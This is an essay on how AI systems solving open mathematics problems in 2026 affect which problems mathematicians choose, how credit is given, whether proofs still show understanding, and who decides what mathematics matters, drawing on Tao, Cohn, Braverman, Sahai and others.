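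In September 2026 Tao compared mathematics to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water, because it has endless open problems but few good ones. He thinks AI is using up the good problems, and he argues that they will be hard to replace because finding them takes a sense of which problems are hard and how hard they are. The promising ones are neither too easy nor too hard. Known methods almost work on them, and the failure shows that something is missing.

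As an invented example, suppose 10 of a field's 100 open problems are fruitful, and standard methods fail on 8 of those 10 and on 18 of the other 90. Of the 26 problems they fail on, 8 (31%) are fruitful, compared with 10% of the whole list, so difficulty is a useful guide to fruitfulness. Now suppose an AI system solves four out of five of the fruitful problems and four out of five of the rest. Of the 20 it leaves unsolved, 2 (10%) are fruitful, the same share as in the whole list, so difficulty is no longer a useful guide.

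Tao thinks AI has flattened the differences in difficulty in many areas of mathematics. Problems that AI can't solve certainly still exist, but he sees no clear boundary around them because the technology changes too quickly. He also complains that AI companies don't disclose their failures or how they reached their solutions.

The invented example assumes that the problems AI fails to solve are no more fruitful than the rest. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, gives a reason to doubt this. He thinks all the AI solutions so far have combined existing techniques. If he is right, a problem AI has failed to solve probably needs a new idea, and may be a better choice than one that only people have tried and failed to solve. Mathematicians could use AI's failures to choose problems if they knew what AI had tried. A list of the roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model made no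 progress would be a start, though a newer model might solve many of them within months.

Tao also worries that mathematicians will start keeping their best ideas for problems to themselves. He argues that a promising problem is now the scarce resource, and that even a rumour about one can attract enough AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. OpenAI's own account supports him, since a rumour was enough to set off its work. The rumour turned out to be about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, who had solved a different version of the problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release.

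Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that mathematicians who suggest open problems get much less back if a company solves one and moves on. Mathematicians publish lists of open problems as an invitation to others. Someone who takes up a problem benefits from the judgement of the person who suggested it, and in return helps everyone understand the solution and suggests new problems. Cohn spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, which won her a Fields Medal. He would have liked to solve it himself, but he considers himself better off because her solution opened up several lines of work that he could join.

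Mathematicians could reduce the damage by changing what they reward. Sussman (2026), in *Only Anatevka*, quotes a petition warning that people might be "forced" to abandon projects when an AI system proves the same result first. He asks who would be forcing them. A second proof by a different route can add a lot of understanding, but mathematicians have built a system that gives most of the credit to the first. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, also want the profession to care less about who was first and more about judgement and understanding. This would make it safer to share a problem, but it wouldn't restore the clues that difficulty used to provide.

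### When a solution no longer shows understanding

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao published a declaration that he and 24 other Fields medallists had signed, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Two days later it had almost 5,000 signatures, according to Goedecke's *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (2026).

The signatories call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. They describe famous problems as landmarks that mathematicians used to reach only by finding new ideas. Others then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. An AI company that treats the landmark as the goal can reach it without any of this happening. The signatories fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground".

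The first evidence on Navier–Stokes fits this description. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof but found it very hard to learn anything from. That report came only two weeks after the announcement, and people often need much longer to digest a major proof. The Riemann hypothesis will be a harder test. Dupré reports that Alpöge's proof fills more than 250,000 pages, which would take about ten years to read at 100 pages every working day. Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) describes the computer-checked version as 17 million lines of code.

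Cohn's title borrows a term from programming, where "technical debt" means the work that a quick solution leaves for somebody to do later. He finds that AI models solve problems much better than they explain the solutions, and often produce needlessly complicated proofs. The proofs may contain important new ideas, but somebody has to dig them out, and mathematicians get little credit for that. His example of such debt comes from a human mathematician, Shinichi Mochizuki, who published what he believes is a proof of the ABC conjecture, another famous problem about whole numbers. Cohn says that even if the proof is correct, it has had little of the effect it should have had, because the wider community hasn't been able to understand it.

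Cohn also thinks people can't work out what they need to know if they lack some crucial understanding. Outsiders who bring a question to a mathematician usually haven't asked the one that would help them most, and the two sides have to find it together. Mathematicians who stopped studying proofs would be in the same position as those outsiders. They could still get answers from AI, but they would get worse at deciding what to ask.

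That is a reason to study the solutions rather than leave problems unsolved. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that open problems shouldn't be preserved just to protect a familiar way of working. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Litt thinks people's understanding can deepen even if AI comes to produce most of the interesting mathematics, but he finds it plausible that understanding will stall if universities don't adapt.

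If proofs no longer show who understands what, mathematicians need another sign of understanding. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have given it for proofs of open problems. Such work is harder to judge than a proof. Goedecke points out that anyone can see that a famous problem has been solved, but hardly anyone can tell quickly whether a new concept is worth having. He invents the "Goedecke set", the numbers whose digits add up to a prime, such as 12 and 14, and asks who cares. Explanations may be easier to judge than concepts, because readers can test whether an explanation helps them solve problems they couldn't before.

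### Record curves from a human technique

A search for unusual elliptic curves shows how far AI can get with a goal and a method that people supplied. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form

*y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*

where *a* and *b* are fixed numbers that avoid a few exceptional combinations. Number theorists look for solutions in which *x* and *y* are whole numbers or fractions. One solution often leads to others. The curve *y*² = *x*³ − 2 contains the point (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The straight line that just touches the curve there meets it again at (1.29, 0.383), which is another solution in fractions. On this curve, steps of this kind lead from (3, 5) to every such solution. Other curves need several independent starting points, and the number they need is the curve's rank.

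Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. The Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record had risen only to 29 by 2024. In August 2026, Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31. Bischoff reports in *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that they needed a few days and a fairly simple prompt, although both knew the subject well.

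Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, followed the search in November. Samuel Li, a chip engineer and amateur number theorist, estimates that he and others have looked through about 10¹⁹ curves. They have found three of rank at least 32. All the new records came from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, slicing a particular surface in the right way. Li has since found several other surfaces that work about as well, so the search has also added to the method.

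The record is a good target for AI because a higher rank is a clear improvement, but it is a poor guide to whether ranks have a limit. Neither finding a curve of rank 33 nor failing another trillion times would settle that. Blair Butler, one of the people who found a rank-32 curve, told Quanta that saying anything about a limit seems to need "some kind of genuine new idea". His collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has one. A much faster search has raised the record without bringing the larger question visibly closer to an answer, but this doesn't show that people are better than AI at this kind of problem.

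### Disagreement about AI's ideas

Avigad's view that AI solutions piece together known techniques fits the curve search well, and it also fits some of the work on fluids. Buckmaster insisted that the key ideas there belonged to the mathematicians Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

The computer scientist Amit Sahai has had a different experience. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) writes that the AI systems he has worked with are "already producing beautiful new ideas", well beyond calculations or arguments that a strong researcher would already understand. Both men are experts describing what they have seen, and they may have seen different results. The line between a new idea and a clever combination of old ones is also vague. Human mathematicians combine known techniques too, and people may call the result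 new when they can't see where the parts came from.

Avigad gives a separate reason to think that training will leave models weak at choosing directions. In 1853 Bernhard Riemann offered his examiner, Carl Friedrich Gauss, three topics for a lecture. Gauss reportedly chose the one Riemann had prepared least. The lecture changed geometry, and decades later its ideas were central to Einstein's general theory of relativity. Avigad, who credits the point to Matthew Ballard, says that no reinforcement learning could have rewarded Riemann's decisions, because the benefits were too scattered and came too late.

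That is true, but feedback from relativity couldn't have trained Riemann or Gauss either, because both died before Einstein was born. They must have learned what they knew about promising ideas from earlier mathematics and from other people, and language models have been trained on most of what those people wrote. So the example counts against training on distant outcomes, but a model might still acquire good judgement in another way.

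### Whether importance is up to people

The Princeton mathematician Mark Braverman thinks that AI's abilities can't settle this question, however far they improve. The argument of Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, comes down to three steps:

1. People assign importance to mathematics. They don't discover it there, as a physicist discovers a constant of nature.
2. They assign it as a community and for their own purposes, such as understanding, enjoyment or practical use.
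3. So a machine "cannot decide what matters to *us*", however capable it is.

He supports the first step by pointing out that all true theorems are equally true and most have no direct use, so their significance must come from the value people give them. He therefore sees nothing dishonest in mathematicians valuing proofs less now that AI can produce them easily. He writes that nobody would blame appraisers for marking down gold soon after somebody learned to make it.

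But gold would conduct electricity just as well if it were cheap, and abundant proofs don't change what a theorem leads to. Elliptic curves, which mathematicians studied for centuries as a curiosity, now help protect web traffic, though no community decided that they would. Hardy would have rejected the argument's first step, because he thought a theorem's seriousness lay in the ideas it connects.

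Importance seems to have two parts, and Braverman is right about one of them. Suppose theorem A has a 40% chance of leading to a faster algorithm and a 10% chance of explaining a puzzle in geometry, while theorem B has a 10% chance of leading to the algorithm and a 40% chance of explaining the puzzle. Someone who cares equally about both outcomes has no reason to prefer either theorem. Someone who cares three times as much about the explanation would score A at 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.7 and B at 0.1 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.3. The percentages are predictions about fruitfulness, and a machine might become much better than people at making them. The factor of three is a statement of what that person values, so no amount of mathematical ability would show that it should have been two.

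The second step leaves open who belongs to the community, and so whose assignment of importance counts. Braverman lists mathematicians who value understanding, competition, joy, education or applications, and wants them to argue it out. After OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics, or AHM (2026), objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work and have their own vision of progress. Altman appealed to what the whole world deserves. Engineers, taxpayers and the people at OpenAI also have a stake in mathematics. In practice, whoever pays for the computing has a large say. Landymore puts the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof at about $10 million, which few mathematics departments could spend on one problem.

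OpenAI took mathematicians' advice on publishing but still chose the problems itself. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company says it drew on an independent advisory group's recommendations when deciding how to release its results. AHM replies that the group's first statement began by advising companies not to test advanced problems on internal models at all.

Even if the first two steps are right, the third doesn't quite follow. Something can be for a person's benefit without that person being the best judge of it. Medical treatment is for the patient, but a doctor may know better which treatment will do what the patient wants. Cohn describes mathematicians as having the doctor's role when outsiders bring them the wrong question. An AI system that understood more mathematics than anyone could likewise tell mathematicians which problems would serve their aims.

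A model might also learn to predict the community's verdict, and some already do so in part by predicting citations or the theorems that authors single out. That wouldn't refute Braverman, who accepts that AI can help people explore and evaluate questions. His claim is about who has the authority to decide, and predicting decisions more accurately doesn't give a model that authority, just as a polling company doesn't elect anyone by predicting the result.

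People could still hand this authority to AI systems, though, and might hardly notice. Sahai imagines many research groups, each spending a term or a year on one set of AI ideas until its members understand them. Braverman puts the number of academic research mathematicians in the United States at about 8,000. In groups of five, with each group spending a year on one set, they could study 1,600 sets a year if they did nothing else. OpenAI's October release alone contained 372 results, so four or five releases of that size would occupy every group for the year. Somebody would have to decide which results deserve a group, and the obvious shortcut is to ask an AI system to rank them. This has begun in a small way, since Leech and colleagues measured the October release partly by counting how many of its results (90) were on a "top 500" list of open problems that AI systems had ranked.

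If most mathematicians followed such a ranking, their choices would no longer be independent evidence of what they value. A later model trained on those choices would mostly learn from the earlier model's ranking. Braverman's conclusion would still be true in principle, since people could take the decision back. But they would need enough independent judgement to notice that the ranking had gone wrong. He thinks a community can be a credible judge only while plenty of its members are doing mathematics.

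Sahai worries about the same habit where the stakes are higher. He imagines an AI system that designs a huge fusion power plant on principles no human had conceived of, and proves that it is safe. The proof would apply only to a mathematical model of the plant, so people would still have to ask how well that model fits reality. He calls letting AI answer that as well "a serious position", but objects that enormously consequential decisions would then rest on reasons that no human community understands. He also accepts that human involvement doesn't automatically improve a technical decision, so his case rests largely on the value of people having a real say in their future, even where they wouldn't choose better. Deferring to a ranking of open problems has no such obvious danger, so it is an easier habit to fall into.
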